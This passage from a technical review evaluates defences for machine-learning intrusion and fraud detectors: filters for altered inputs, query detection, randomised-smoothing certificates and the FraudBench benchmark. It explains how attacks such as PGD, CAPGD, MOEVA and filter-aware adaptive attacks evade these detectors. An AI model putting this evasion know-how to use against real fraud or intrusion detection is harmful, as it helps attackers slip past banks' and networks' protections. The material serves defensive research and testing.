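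Debicha and colleagues compared TAD with a filter that runs an ordinary detector alongside an adversarially trained one and treats a flow as altered if their labels differ. Both detectors should label an unaltered flow correctly, while only the ordinary one should mislabel an altered attack. The filter averaged 71.7% on NSL-KDD and 74.1% on CIC-IDS2017, compared with 81.9% and 88.7% for TAD.

Much of TAD's lead comes from attacks it had trained on. On unfamiliar attacks, the disagreement method averaged 67% and 69%, compared with TAD's 72% and 83%. After training on FGSM, however, the disagreement method recognized Carlini-Wagner examples in CIC-IDS2017 with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for TAD. It misses any attack that fools both models and raises a false alarm whenever they disagree about ordinary traffic.

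Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, built a filter for networks of connected devices from 13 small models, each using one feature. They weighted each model by how many altered flows it caught in a separate evaluation, then combined the outputs. They call this bagging, which usually means training models on random samples of the data. The attack changes a flow's duration and the packets and bytes it sends, so five of the 13 models use features it leaves unchanged, such as ports.

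Four undefended detectors caught an average of about 55% of altered flows. The filter raised this to 69% with the better of two methods for combining outputs, and gains ranged from 10 points for XGBoost to 19 for a nearest-neighbour detector. Recall on unaltered flows was above 90%, so the filter restored between 31% and 40% of the lost detection. The filter had been trained on the same kind of attack used in the test, and a single ordinary classifier trained that way did nearly as well for three of the four detectors. Processing took about 2.3 times as long as with one classifier.

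One result also casts doubt on how the paper counted detections. With the other way of combining answers, a decision tree's detection rate in one test fell from 50% to 39% after the filter was added. A filter that blocks extra flows cannot reduce the number stopped, so the two rounds may have used different flows, or the count may have left out the flows the filter blocked. The paper gives no false-alarm rate.

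Alatawi combines the filter and the detector. The ensemble of LightGBM models that cut average attack success to 3% sorts flows into three classes: normal, attack and altered attack. An altered flow evades detection only if the ensemble classifies it as normal, so confusing the two malicious classes does not let an attack through. Seven of the eight attacks never succeeded, but the query-based attack ZOO succeeded 27% of the time. Ensembles trained without altered flows let 52% to 60% of them through, so most of the improvement comes from training on these attacks.

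### Reconstruction error

A filter can avoid depending on known attacks by learning only what ordinary inputs look like. It uses a generative model that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary inputs. The model rebuilds unfamiliar patterns less accurately, so the filter flags any input whose *reconstruction error*, the difference between the input and its rebuilt version, exceeds a threshold.

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection System with GAN*, used a network of this kind to remove altered flows before they reach the detector. According to Alatwi and Morisset, the filter improved accuracy by 26.46% against PGD and 11.85% against FGSM. PGD had lowered accuracy by 28.23% and FGSM by 60.46%. If all these figures are percentage points, the filter recovered 94% of the accuracy lost to PGD but only 20% of that lost to FGSM.

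The PGD test was probably weak, since PGD normally does at least as much damage as its one-step version. The review also describes the filter's effect on a third attack, a variant of FGSM, as unclear.

Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, report much higher figures. The detector they protect is itself an autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input. It reads 235 packets at a time as a grid of bits, with one row per packet, and the attack alters only the 32 columns that record the delays between packets. Their first filter therefore calculates

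S = reconstruction error in the 32 timing columns / total reconstruction error

and flags the grid if S is at least 0.16. For traffic from cameras, S averaged about 0.04 before the attack and 0.32 after it. The second filter is a small autoencoder that sees only the delays.

The first filter caught 99.7% of 39,058 altered grids and wrongly flagged two of 39,058 clean ones. The second caught 98.6% of 1,342 altered samples and wrongly flagged one of 1,342 clean ones. But the first filter caught only 28% of port scans and 24% of service scans aimed at a smart bulb. It missed 111 grids in total, so those scans must have made up a tiny part of the test.

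The paper gives "clean" scores for a type of attack, which suggests that at least some of the clean samples were unaltered attacks. If so, the false-alarm figures are a less reliable estimate of how often the filters would flag ordinary traffic.

The results also don't show how much lost detection the filters restore. The first filter worked on altered grids that existed only in the computer's memory. When the researchers saved these grids as packets, they had to round the delays and keep the packets in order, and the detector's error returned almost to its level for the unaltered attack. The second filter worked on the saved packets, many of which the original detector would probably have caught anyway.

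### Spotting someone who is probing

Attackers who search for a weakness by trial and error send many similar inputs. Suppose a bank sees payments of €480, €470 and €460 at the same shop within an hour, each from a different stolen card. Each payment may look unaltered on its own, but together they suggest that someone is looking for the amount at which payments start to pass. A query filter stores recent inputs, measures how close each new one is to them, and raises an alarm when too many near-copies arrive.

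Query detection has received little testing in this field. In their review, Alatwi and Morisset describe TIKI-TAKA, a framework by Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras that combines query detection with adversarial training and voting among models, but they give no separate result for query detection. Query detection can miss an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts or machines, or a transfer attack, which may need no queries to the real detector. It can also raise false alarms on honest devices, since a sensor may send almost the same message every minute.

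Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, try to mislead attackers who probe the detector, rather than block their traffic. Their method monitors the system's response time and processor use for sudden shifts, then adds random noise to the features furthest from their usual values before the detector reads them. The noise is meant to reduce what attackers can learn from the detector's reactions.

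They tested it with a random forest that caught 97% of attacks on clean data.

| Attack | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended | Recall, undefended | Recall, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 85.2% | 89.1% | 18% | 3% |
| Transfer | 25.5% | 61.5% | 95% | 42% |
| Decision boundary | 17.0% | 90.0% | 10% | 1% |

Recall fell in all three tests, although Ennaji and colleagues present the rise in accuracy as a success. Against silent probing, the recovery share is −19%. The defended detector's accuracy in that test was 89.06%. A detector that flagged nothing would have scored the same, because only 143,849 of the 1,314,720 flows were malicious.

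The paper also reports 99.25% accuracy when the defence acts only on suspicious traffic. In that test, the defence added noise to just 100 flows, and the undefended detector had the same accuracy on clean traffic. The result shows that the defence does not reduce accuracy when it alters very few flows.

### How many alarms are real

Most of these tests contain a much higher share of altered inputs than a bank or network would see. Suppose one input in 10,000 is altered, and a filter catches every altered input but also flags 1% of the unaltered ones. In a million inputs, it would raise 100 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

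In general, the share of alarms that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of inputs that are altered, r is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. Catching more altered inputs hardly helps, because r is already close to its maximum of 1. For half the alarms to be real, f has to fall to about 0.01%.

The next table applies the formula to the two filters of Bunzel and Siwakoti, taking their false-alarm rates at face value.

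| Filter | Real alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example with a 1% false-alarm rate | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Delays only | 99 | 745 | 12% |
| Share of error in timing columns | 100 | 51 | 66% |

The last two rows are based on one and two false alarms, so a few more would change them considerably. The researchers set the delays-only filter's threshold at the 99th percentile of errors on clean traffic. That should produce a false-alarm rate of about 1%, which would put the filter back in the first row.

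This calculation can't be done for most of the other filters because their developers report no false-alarm rate. TAD's best version was 96% accurate on a mixture of all four attacks. If its errors were split evenly between clean and altered flows, it would raise nearly 40,000 false alarms per million inputs. Alatawi's published scores are compatible with any false-alarm rate up to almost 3%.

A larger share of alarms are real during a wave of attacks. If one input in 100 were altered, half the alarms from the 1% filter would be real. A defender could therefore use a filter only during such periods, or use its output only to decide which payments investigators check first. Automatically rejecting everything it flags makes sense only if the false-alarm rate is extremely low.

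### When the attacker targets the filter too

An attacker who faces a detector and a filter needs an input that passes both. For example, if the detector flags inputs with a malicious score of 0.5 or more and the filter flags inputs with an alteration score of 0.5 or more, the attacker needs an input that scores below 0.5 on both.

| Version of the attack | Malicious score | Alteration score | Result |
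|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.10 | Detector flags it |
| Altered to fool the detector | 0.20 | 0.80 | Filter flags it |
| Altered to fool both | 0.45 | 0.40 | Passes |

The second version lowers the malicious score much further than necessary, which makes the alteration conspicuous. An attacker who knows about the filter can stop at a score of 0.45 and make a less obvious change. An attacker with access to both models can use a gradient attack such as PGD to lower the two scores together. The filter still helps if it blocks some changes that would have worked without it, or makes the remaining ones harder to make. It stops the attack completely only if no change gets past both models.

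The attacker may not need to know that the filter exists. Someone who submits inputs and sees only which ones get through is already searching for inputs that evade both the filter and the detector.

Debicha and colleagues justify TAD partly by saying that detecting altered inputs is somewhat easier than classifying them correctly. They cite Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* for this claim. According to its subtitle, the two researchers bypassed ten detection methods.

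None of the filter studies with published test details included an attack designed to evade the filter. Debicha and colleagues assumed that an attacker facing TAD knew everything about the intrusion detector and nothing about the defence. In the later work on connected devices, the attacker built a substitute for the detector but not for the filter. Alatawi's transferred attacks were not designed to evade the defences. Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed an attacker unaware of their filters and left adaptive attacks to future work. They acknowledged that someone who altered fields other than the delays might evade both filters.

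## Proving that small changes cannot evade a detector

Tests of filters and adversarial training show how well a defence handles the attacks that were tried. A certificate covers every attack within its bound, including ones nobody has thought of. *Randomised smoothing* produces certificates by running the detector on many noisy copies of an input and taking a majority vote of its outputs. It needs only those outputs, so it works with neural networks, boosted trees and language models.

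### From a vote to a radius

To certify one flow, a defender takes four steps:

1. Make many copies of the flow's features, and add to each feature of each copy a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Let the detector label every copy, and take the commonest label as the answer.
3. From the votes, calculate p, a lower bound on the probability that a fresh noisy copy would get the same label.
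4. If p is above one half, calculate the certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off a share p of a normal distribution. It is 0 when p is 0.5, about 1 when p is 0.84 and about 2 when p is 0.977. R is a distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the features. An attacker can therefore spend it on one large change or spread it over many small ones.

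Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the formula in 2019. In outline, the noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the original flow, and an attacker who alters the flow moves the cloud. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the vote can change. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, identifies the worst case. All the dissenting copies lie on the side towards which the attacker is moving, behind a flat boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p). If the attacker moves the flow by a distance r, the winning label keeps at least this share of the vote:

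Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

The label's share of the votes stays above one half until r reaches R. Any other arrangement of the copies that received a different label would leave this label with more votes, so the radius R holds for every detector with the same p.

Suppose a defender uses σ = 0.25 and 200 copies, and wants a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 200 copies agree, p might be slightly below 1. The chance that all 200 agree is p^200, which equals 0.001 when p is about 0.966, so the defender uses 0.966 as the lower bound. The radius is then σ × Φ⁻¹(0.966), or about 0.25 × 1.826 = 0.456.

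The defender wants to cover an attacker who can change each of 14 features by up to 0.05. The longest such change is 0.05 × √14, or about 0.187, so a radius of 0.456 is more than enough. The table shows what happens when fewer copies agree.

| Copies that agree, of 200 | Lower bound on p | Radius | Change covered in each of 14 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.966 | 0.456 | 0.122 |
| 173 | 0.776 | 0.189 | 0.051 |
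| 150 | 0.645 | 0.093 | 0.025 |
| 122 | below 0.5 | none | none |

If 150 copies agree, the detector still has a clear majority, but the certificate covers only half of the change the defender is worried about. At least 173 copies must agree to cover all of it.

The certificate applies only to the voting version of the detector, so the defender has to add the noise and run the vote on live traffic. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong.

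Researchers summarise these results as *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the voting detector labels correctly with a radius of at least r. Like ordinary accuracy, it can be high for a detector that labels everything legitimate, since that detector's answer never changes. Certified recall, calculated on malicious inputs alone, would be more useful, because no attack within radius r can push recall below it.

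### Fitting the noise to each feature

Randomised smoothing was developed for images, where every feature is a pixel. Traffic features differ much more from one another. A detector may change its answer when the delays between packets shift slightly but tolerate large changes in packet length. Equal noise gives every feature the same radius, so the most sensitive features limit the radius for the rest. A σ small enough for the delays makes the certified radius for packet length needlessly small, but a larger σ distorts the delays so much that the detector's votes on the noisy copies disagree.

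*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2023) gives each feature its own amount of noise. It multiplies the noise for feature i by a weight wᵢ, which also multiplies the radius for that feature. Training finds the weights by pushing correctly labelled noisy copies outwards and pulling wrongly labelled ones back, until the copies gather near the boundary where the detector changes its answer. A second search then scales all the noise up or down to get the largest average radius. BARS fits the noise separately for each class of traffic and can draw it from distributions other than the normal.

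The researchers tested BARS on Kitsune and two other neural detectors, CADE, which detects kinds of traffic missing from its training data, and ACID, which sorts flows into known classes. They plotted certified accuracy curves and summarised each by its mean radius, counting the radius as 0 for wrongly labelled flows.

| Detector and traffic | Mean radius, equal noise | Mean radius, BARS |
|---|---|---|
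| Kitsune, ordinary traffic | 0.195 | 0.421 |
| CADE, password guessing | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| ACID, flooding attack | 0.141 | 0.186 |
| ACID, botnet | 0.342 | 0.511 |

BARS had a larger mean radius than equal noise for all ten kinds of traffic tested. But these figures average the radius over features as well as flows, which can hide a feature with a small radius. For the flooding attack, the mean over all features is 0.186, but the radius is only 0.052 for the number of bytes in the sender's initial window, which an attacker sets directly.

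Many of the certificates also have little to do with evasion. BARS does not certify traffic that Kitsune flags as abnormal or CADE flags as new, so its certificates for these two detectors mainly show that small disturbances will not cause false alarms on familiar traffic. Only ACID's certificates directly address an attacker who wants malicious traffic to pass as ordinary.

Training on the fitted noise also helped in ordinary tests. Retraining ACID reduced PGD's success rate in getting password-guessing flows past it from 100% to 40%. The recovery share is 60% if ACID detected the unaltered flows as well as before. The success rate of an attack that uses a generative network fell only from 100% to 85%. Retraining CADE on noisy copies of ordinary traffic cut its false-positive rate from 3.5% to 1.9% without causing it to miss any new kind of attack, an unusual case of a robustness method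 reducing false alarms.

BARS is also fairly fast. It certified 10,000 ordinary flows for CADE in about 11 seconds, while α-CROWN, a method that analyses the network's internal calculations instead of sampling, took 97 minutes.

### Extending the certified region

BARS calculates the radius from the vote share alone. *MARS* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also uses the share's gradient, which measures how the share changes as the flow's features change. If the share rises in one direction, the certified region can extend further that way. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* had introduced this use of the gradient for image classifiers, and MARS combines it with noise fitted to each feature.

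Huang and colleagues tested MARS on CADE and ACID. For CADE, certified accuracy stayed at 100% up to a radius of 0.4, whereas with earlier methods it began to drop sharply just above 0.15. For ACID, MARS remained clearly better than earlier methods up to a radius of 1.5. The CADE results cover only familiar kinds of traffic, so, like the BARS results, they show little about evasion.

Huang (2025), in *Research on Key Techniques for Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, reports that MARS increased the mean radius by 12.23% over BARS, but most of that gain comes from one result. The nine results behind the average range from 0.03% to 93.66%, and the largest is for password guessing. Without it, the average gain is 2%. The median of all nine is 0.23%, so for most kinds of traffic the two methods prove almost the same radius.

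MARS also has the advantage of certifying more measures of distance than BARS. BARS limits the square root of the summed squares of the changes, but a defender may prefer to limit the largest change to any one feature, as in the tests with FGSM and PGD. MARS provides both kinds of certificate, and a third that limits the sum of the changes.

In attacks on ACID's botnet detection, MARS raised accuracy over the undefended detector by 34% when PGD could change every feature by up to 0.2, and by 14% when the limit was on total distance instead. ACID was most sensitive to the delays between packets, and delaying a packet is one of the easiest changes an attacker can make. It was least sensitive to the length of outgoing packets.

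### Padding, delays and inserted packets

BARS and MARS measure changes to a list of features, but an attacker changes packets, and adding one packet can change the list drastically. Suppose a detector reads the sizes of a flow's first four packets, which are 60, 1,500, 1,500 and 40 bytes. Padding the last packet by 100 bytes moves the list a distance of 100. Inserting a 100-byte dummy packet at the front changes the list to 100, 60, 1,500 and 1,500, a distance of about 2,050. A radius large enough to cover the inserted packet would also cover almost any traffic.

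*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) certifies flows against padding, delays and inserted packets together. It accounts for all three when generating the noisy copies, then derives a certified region defined by the same three changes. This region matches what an attacker can do better than any distance between lists of features does.

Yan and colleagues tested CertTA on six traffic-analysis models that represent flows in different ways, using three categories of attack. The software release, *USENIX Security'25 CertTA* (2025), includes the two datasets, CICDOH20 and TIISSRC23. In their abstract, they describe the guarantees as significantly stronger than those of earlier methods but give no certified accuracy, so one cannot tell from the abstract alone how much padding or delay a typical certificate allows.

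### Smoothing only what the attacker controls

In July 2026, Li proposed *traffic-aware smoothing*, which adds noise only to the features that an attacker controls directly. The certificate therefore covers only changes to those features. Li tested the method on two 8-billion-parameter language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which take a flow's features as text and output a class.

A language model can react unpredictably when the numbers in its input change. Li therefore fine-tuned the models on each original flow and two noisy copies of it. The next table gives certified accuracy at the radius needed to cover a change of 0.05 in every controllable feature.

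| Dataset | Controllable features | Radius needed | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 0.187 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 0.250 | 65.0% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022, two noisy copies | 27 | 0.260 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| RT-IoT2022, four noisy copies | 27 | 0.260 | 65.5% | 64.9% |

The method proved robustness for 55% to 100% of flows on the first two datasets but for almost none on RT-IoT2022, which contains traffic from many kinds of connected device. The models there had not learned to classify noisy flows consistently, and LLaMA3-8B abstained on 78% of flows. Doubling the number of noisy copies in training largely fixed this. But it is not a safe default, because it also lowered LLaMA3-8B's certified accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76% to 61% at a radius of 0.05.

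These percentages come from only 120 to 168 flows per dataset, split about equally between classes. On CIC-IDS-2018, at a radius of 0.05, Li certified 82% of malicious flows with LLaMA3-8B and 73% with Qwen3-8B. Combined with the overall figures, this implies that only about 60% of ordinary flows received a correct, certified label with LLaMA3-8B, and about 50% with Qwen3-8B. The rest were mislabelled or left without a certificate, and an operator would have to decide whether to block or pass each flow on which the detector abstains.

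Voting also helped against an attack transferred from a boosted-tree model, though the attack was not designed to defeat a voting detector. On CIC-IDS-2018, voting roughly halved the attack success rate, from about 16% to 8.6% at a budget of 0.05 and from about 19% to 8.6% at 0.15.

### Training noise and test noise

Li first compared noise on only the features an attacker can control with equal noise on all features. On CIC-IDS-2018 with LLaMA3-8B, the first certified 76% of flows and the second 4%. This gap is not strong evidence for concentrating noise on the controllable features, because the model had trained only with noise on those features.

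For a fair comparison, Li trained separate models with equal noise on all features. The table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05.

| Noise in training | Noise in the vote | CIC, LLaMA3 | CIC, Qwen3 | HIKARI, LLaMA3 | HIKARI, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Controllable features | 21% | 14% | 33% | 57% |
| Controllable features | Controllable features | 76% | 68% | 82% | 100% |
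| Controllable features | All features | 4% | 22% | 33% | 98% |
| All features | All features | 57% | 64% | 99% | 99% |

Matching the two kinds of noise accounts for most of the 72-point gap. When they match, traffic-aware smoothing's lead on CIC-IDS-2018 shrinks to 19 points for LLaMA3-8B and 4 for Qwen3-8B, and on HIKARI-2021 equal noise does better for LLaMA3-8B. Li also tested the models trained on noise in all features by adding noise to randomly chosen features during the vote. Average certified accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% when Li added noise to the same number of controllable features.

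A certificate covers changes only to the features chosen for it, so a defender should choose the features an attacker could change rather than pick them at random. The defender also needs to match the training noise, because otherwise the defender cannot prove anything for most flows.

Boosted trees may need less preparation than language models. When trained without noise, XGBoost had a certified accuracy of 53% to 74% on the three datasets, and LightGBM had 37% to 80%. These results are encouraging for banks and network operators that already use trees. Trees also need much less computation to run 200 times per flow, while Li rules out real-time use of the language-model version because it needs too much.

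### Changes outside the bound

A certificate gives no protection against a change larger than its radius. Covering changes of up to 0.15 in each of 14 features, roughly the largest that Li considers plausible, requires a radius of 0.561. With σ = 0.25, 200 copies can prove a radius of at most 0.456, even when all of them give the same result. Using 10,000 copies would raise that limit to about 0.80 but take 50 times as much computation.

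Adding more noise increases the median radius with little loss of accuracy. For LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018, raising σ to 0.50 increased the median radius from 0.456 to 0.762, while the voting detector's accuracy fell from 82% to 81%. At σ = 1.00, the median radius was 0.958 and accuracy was 78%. A defender should therefore decide which changes to cover, choose σ to match, and check the detector's accuracy at that noise level.

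Features with only two values, such as TCP flags, are a particular problem. Switching a flag on or off changes its value by 1.0, more than twice the largest radius that can be certified with σ = 0.25 and 200 copies, so the certificates in the table of three datasets do not cover an attacker who changes even one flag. Li correctly points out that a change of 0.15 cannot flip a flag, but this does not restrict an attacker, who sends packets with the flag either on or off.

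In October 2025, researchers reported that changes to the packets themselves could take flows beyond the bound that BARS certifies. The proof still holds, because it applies only inside the bound. Monotonic classifiers provide a different guarantee, which covers changes of any size but only in one direction.

### Certificates for payments

Wang, Huang, Yan, Li and their colleagues tested all four methods on network traffic. Wang and colleagues suggest using BARS on other tabular data, such as features of malware and spam links, but do not mention payments. It is unclear whether anyone has certified a working payment detector, though the mathematics does not rule it out.

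For example, a bank could add noise with a standard deviation of €50 to the amount of the invented €480 purchase. If the detector flagged all 200 noisy copies, the radius would be 1.826 × €50, or about €91. The bank could then be 99.9% confident that the voting detector would flag the same purchase at any amount from €389 to €571.

This certificate would be of limited use against a fraudster, who could spend €300 instead. It would also stop applying if the fraudster made the purchase at noon or switched to another card, because the bank added noise only to the amount. A useful certificate for payments would have to cover every amount worth stealing, at any hour. It would therefore be more like CertTA, which covers different kinds of changes together, than like a small radius around one payment.

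## Testing a defended detector

A certificate for small changes does not cover larger ones, so a defender has to attack the detector to find out how it handles them. The defender first specifies what the attacker can do and sets aside later data for the test. The defender then runs attacks that produce only valid records, followed by an attack designed against the defence itself, and finally measures how much performance the defence sacrifices on ordinary data. A shortcut at any of these stages can make a useless defence look excellent. Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench, published in August 2026, to show how much a test's results depend on how it treats invalid records.

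### Fixing the attacker and holding back later data

Before seeing any results, the defender should write down which features the attacker can change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as the random numbers used in each decision, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out from the detector's outputs.

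The test data should come from a later period than the training data, because a deployed detector only classifies new payments or flows. Random splits mix future behaviour into the training data, according to *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026). The defender also has to set the threshold and choose the final model before looking at the test period. One cut-off date may not be enough. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), a detector's F1 ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 across eight chronological splits.

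*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effect of common evaluation mistakes on up to 2,047 datasets. Choosing the best of ten model settings by their test scores inflated the area under the ROC curve (AUC) by 0.040 on average, and the inflation persisted in large datasets. Duplicating rare cases before splitting the data, as researchers might do to balance a fraud dataset, inflated AUC by 0.069 in samples of 2,000 rows. Scaling the features before the split made almost no difference. If researchers choose the best of ten versions of a defence by their test scores and report an AUC gain of 0.03, the defence may not have improved detection.

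### Four versions of one attack

FraudBench uses CAPGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size as it goes. Zeng and colleagues ran it on a small neural network with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations per numerical feature, and treated invalid records in four ways:

- In the unconstrained version, the attack can change any feature, and every altered record counts.
- In the filtered version, the researchers take the same altered records and discard those that break a rule.
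- In the repaired version, the program corrects the record after every step, and the next step starts from the corrected record.
- In the masked version, the program also freezes every feature that a real attacker could not change.

The loan data show how repair works. A formula determines a loan's monthly instalment from its amount, interest rate and term. In a hypothetical attack on a $10,000 loan at 1% a month for 36 months, each step lowers the amount by $300 and moves the instalment to whatever value most reduces the risk score.

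| | Loan | Instalment after the attack's step | Instalment after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $10,000 | n/a | $332.14 |
| Step 1 | $9,700 | $340.00 | $322.18 |
| Step 2 | $9,400 | $330.00 | $312.21 |

The program replaces the impossible instalment with the one the formula gives, then calculates the next gradient at a loan that could exist. The search therefore keeps only the advantage a smaller loan really brings. Without this repair, nothing keeps the amount and the instalment consistent, and the final filter discards nearly every record.

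The next table gives results for Lending Club loans and IEEE-CIS online payments. A "valid change" is an altered record that obeys all the rules and receives a different label from the original. The counts are averages over three runs.

| Attack | Lending Club, PR-AUC | Lending Club, valid changes | IEEE-CIS, PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS, valid changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.308 | n/a | 0.433 | n/a |
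| Unconstrained | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Filtered | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0 |
| Repaired | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 |
| Repaired and masked | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 |

The masked attack produced 2,832.3 valid changes among roughly 26,800 test loans, with the same budget as the filtered attack and fewer features to change. It left the loan model's PR-AUC at about the lowest value possible when a fifth of borrowers default, well below the 0.20 that random scoring would give. The filtered attack makes the same model look almost perfectly safe because filtering only measures how often an attack that ignores validity happens to produce a valid record.

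The count of 2,832 includes any changed label, and Zeng and colleagues do not say that they altered only loans that later defaulted. Some of these cases may therefore be reliable borrowers whom the attack made look risky, which is not evasion.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, handle invalid records differently. Their tool, AURORA, gives an altered record less weight the further it moves beyond a plausible distance, down to a tenth at twice that distance. It also penalizes impossible categories, but only in records beyond the plausible distance. A payment that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard could therefore count in full if it stayed close to the original. Such a payment is useless to a fraudster, so repairing invalid records seems better.

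### Why freezing features had opposite effects

Freezing features raised the number of valid label changes on Lending Club from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3 but cut it on IEEE-CIS from 93.7 to 4.3. On Lending Club, the number rose because a larger share of the changes were valid, while the total barely changed. In the repaired attack, 73.2% of label changes were valid, which implies a total of about 2,829. The masked attack, which freezes features, made 2,832 changes, all of them valid.

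So the mask did not hinder the attacker there. The network relied so heavily on fields that borrowers can influence, such as the loan amount, that the attack could succeed by changing only those. The repair step corrected the instalment but did not enforce every other rule, such as the one that a borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts. Once the mask froze the lender's and credit bureau's fields, the attack could no longer break those rules by accident.

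On IEEE-CIS, the repaired attack changed about 198 labels, but only 4.3 when the features a fraudster cannot alter were held fixed.

That low count is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the test never lets a fraudster switch a category such as a payment's card type. The data encode card type as a list with a 1 for the actual type and a 0 for each of the others. With a budget of 0.1, the attack can lower the 1 to 0.9 and raise a 0 to 0.1, but the repair then restores the original type because its entry is still the largest. Switching categories was enough for Kireev and colleagues to evade an undefended network on the same data.

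The treatment of invalid records can also change which model ranks highest. Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack, which needs no gradient, on three kinds of model. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC under the unconstrained attack (0.109, compared with 0.037 for boosted trees) and the lowest after filtering (0.432, compared with 0.548). Filtering removes most of the attack's effect, so the second ranking mainly reflects how well the models work on clean data. The researchers did not run a repaired version of Square Attack, so a bank cannot tell from either ranking which model would best resist a realistic fraudster.

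### How much the defences restored

FraudBench compares three defences. Adversarial training uses examples from CAPGD. Clipping limits every numerical value to within three standard deviations of the average. The ensemble averages the scores of a logistic regression, boosted trees and the neural network. The table gives PR-AUC under the masked attack, except for the small card dataset, which was tested with the unconstrained attack because it has no usable validity rules. Sparkov is a set of simulated card payments.

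| Dataset | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Small card dataset | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

On Lending Club, adversarial training recovered 0.211 against a loss of 0.203, or 104%. This result is stable, since scores varied by only about 0.004 between runs. On Sparkov, it recovered 0.076 of the 0.125 lost, or 61%. That figure is much less certain because the defended score had a standard deviation of 0.052. Runs one standard deviation below and above the average would give recoveries of 19% and 102%.

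The recovery share is not meaningful for the other two datasets. For IEEE-CIS it is 195%, but this comes from dividing the gain of 0.041 by a loss of only 0.021, which is less than the usual variation between runs. If chance had made the loss 0.010, the same gain would have given 410%, and a loss of 0.050 would have given 82%. For the small card dataset the share is −21%, but each test set has only about ten frauds, so a single fraud that falls from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers PR-AUC by about 0.1, more than the average loss of 0.085.

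Clipping did not help on any of the four datasets. With a budget of 0.1, the attack can push a value past the limit of three standard deviations only if the value was already above 2.9, so clipping rarely undoes an alteration. It also caps genuine extremes, such as unusually large payments, which are often good evidence of fraud. This may be why results on Sparkov were worse with clipping than with no defence.

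The ensemble had the best average on the small card dataset but did very badly on the other three. Its 0.030 on IEEE-CIS is below the 0.035 that random scoring would give. However, Zeng and colleagues do not explain how a gradient attack worked on an ensemble that includes boosted trees. It is also unclear why an attack that barely affected the neural network would do so much damage to an ensemble that averages in the network's output. These scores justify testing an ensemble before relying on it, but they are not enough to rule ensembles out.

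### The limits of FraudBench

Zeng and colleagues ran three training runs per setting on a random tenth of each dataset. They split the data at random, so the results do not show how well a defence would work on later payments. The budget does not account for what a change costs the fraudster or how much the fraud earns.

The comparison of defences also omits the defended network's score on clean data. On Lending Club, the defended network did slightly better under attack than the undefended one did without an attack, so a large loss on clean data seems unlikely there. For Sparkov and IEEE-CIS, the comparison doesn't show how much adversarial training lowered the score on clean data.

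The researchers used CAPGD to generate the adversarial examples for both training and testing. A search attack might have found evasions that CAPGD missed, but they left a broader comparison with search attacks to future work.

### Gradient and search attacks together

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduced CAPGD, a gradient-based attack, and showed that testing with it alone can miss evasions that a search finds. On botnet traffic from CTU-13, CAPGD got no extra flows past any of five neural networks. MOEVA, which breeds and selects altered records over many generations, cut detection by one of them, TabNet, from 96.1% to 0%. Another network, RLN, still caught 94.0% of flows after 100 generations of MOEVA, but fewer than 40% after 200 and none after 1,000. A tester should therefore keep lengthening the search until the detection rate stops changing.

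The researchers combined the two attacks into CAA, which runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA on the inputs that CAPGD failed to change. This made CAA up to five times as fast as MOEVA alone. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) used the same attacks to test large pretrained models for tabular data.

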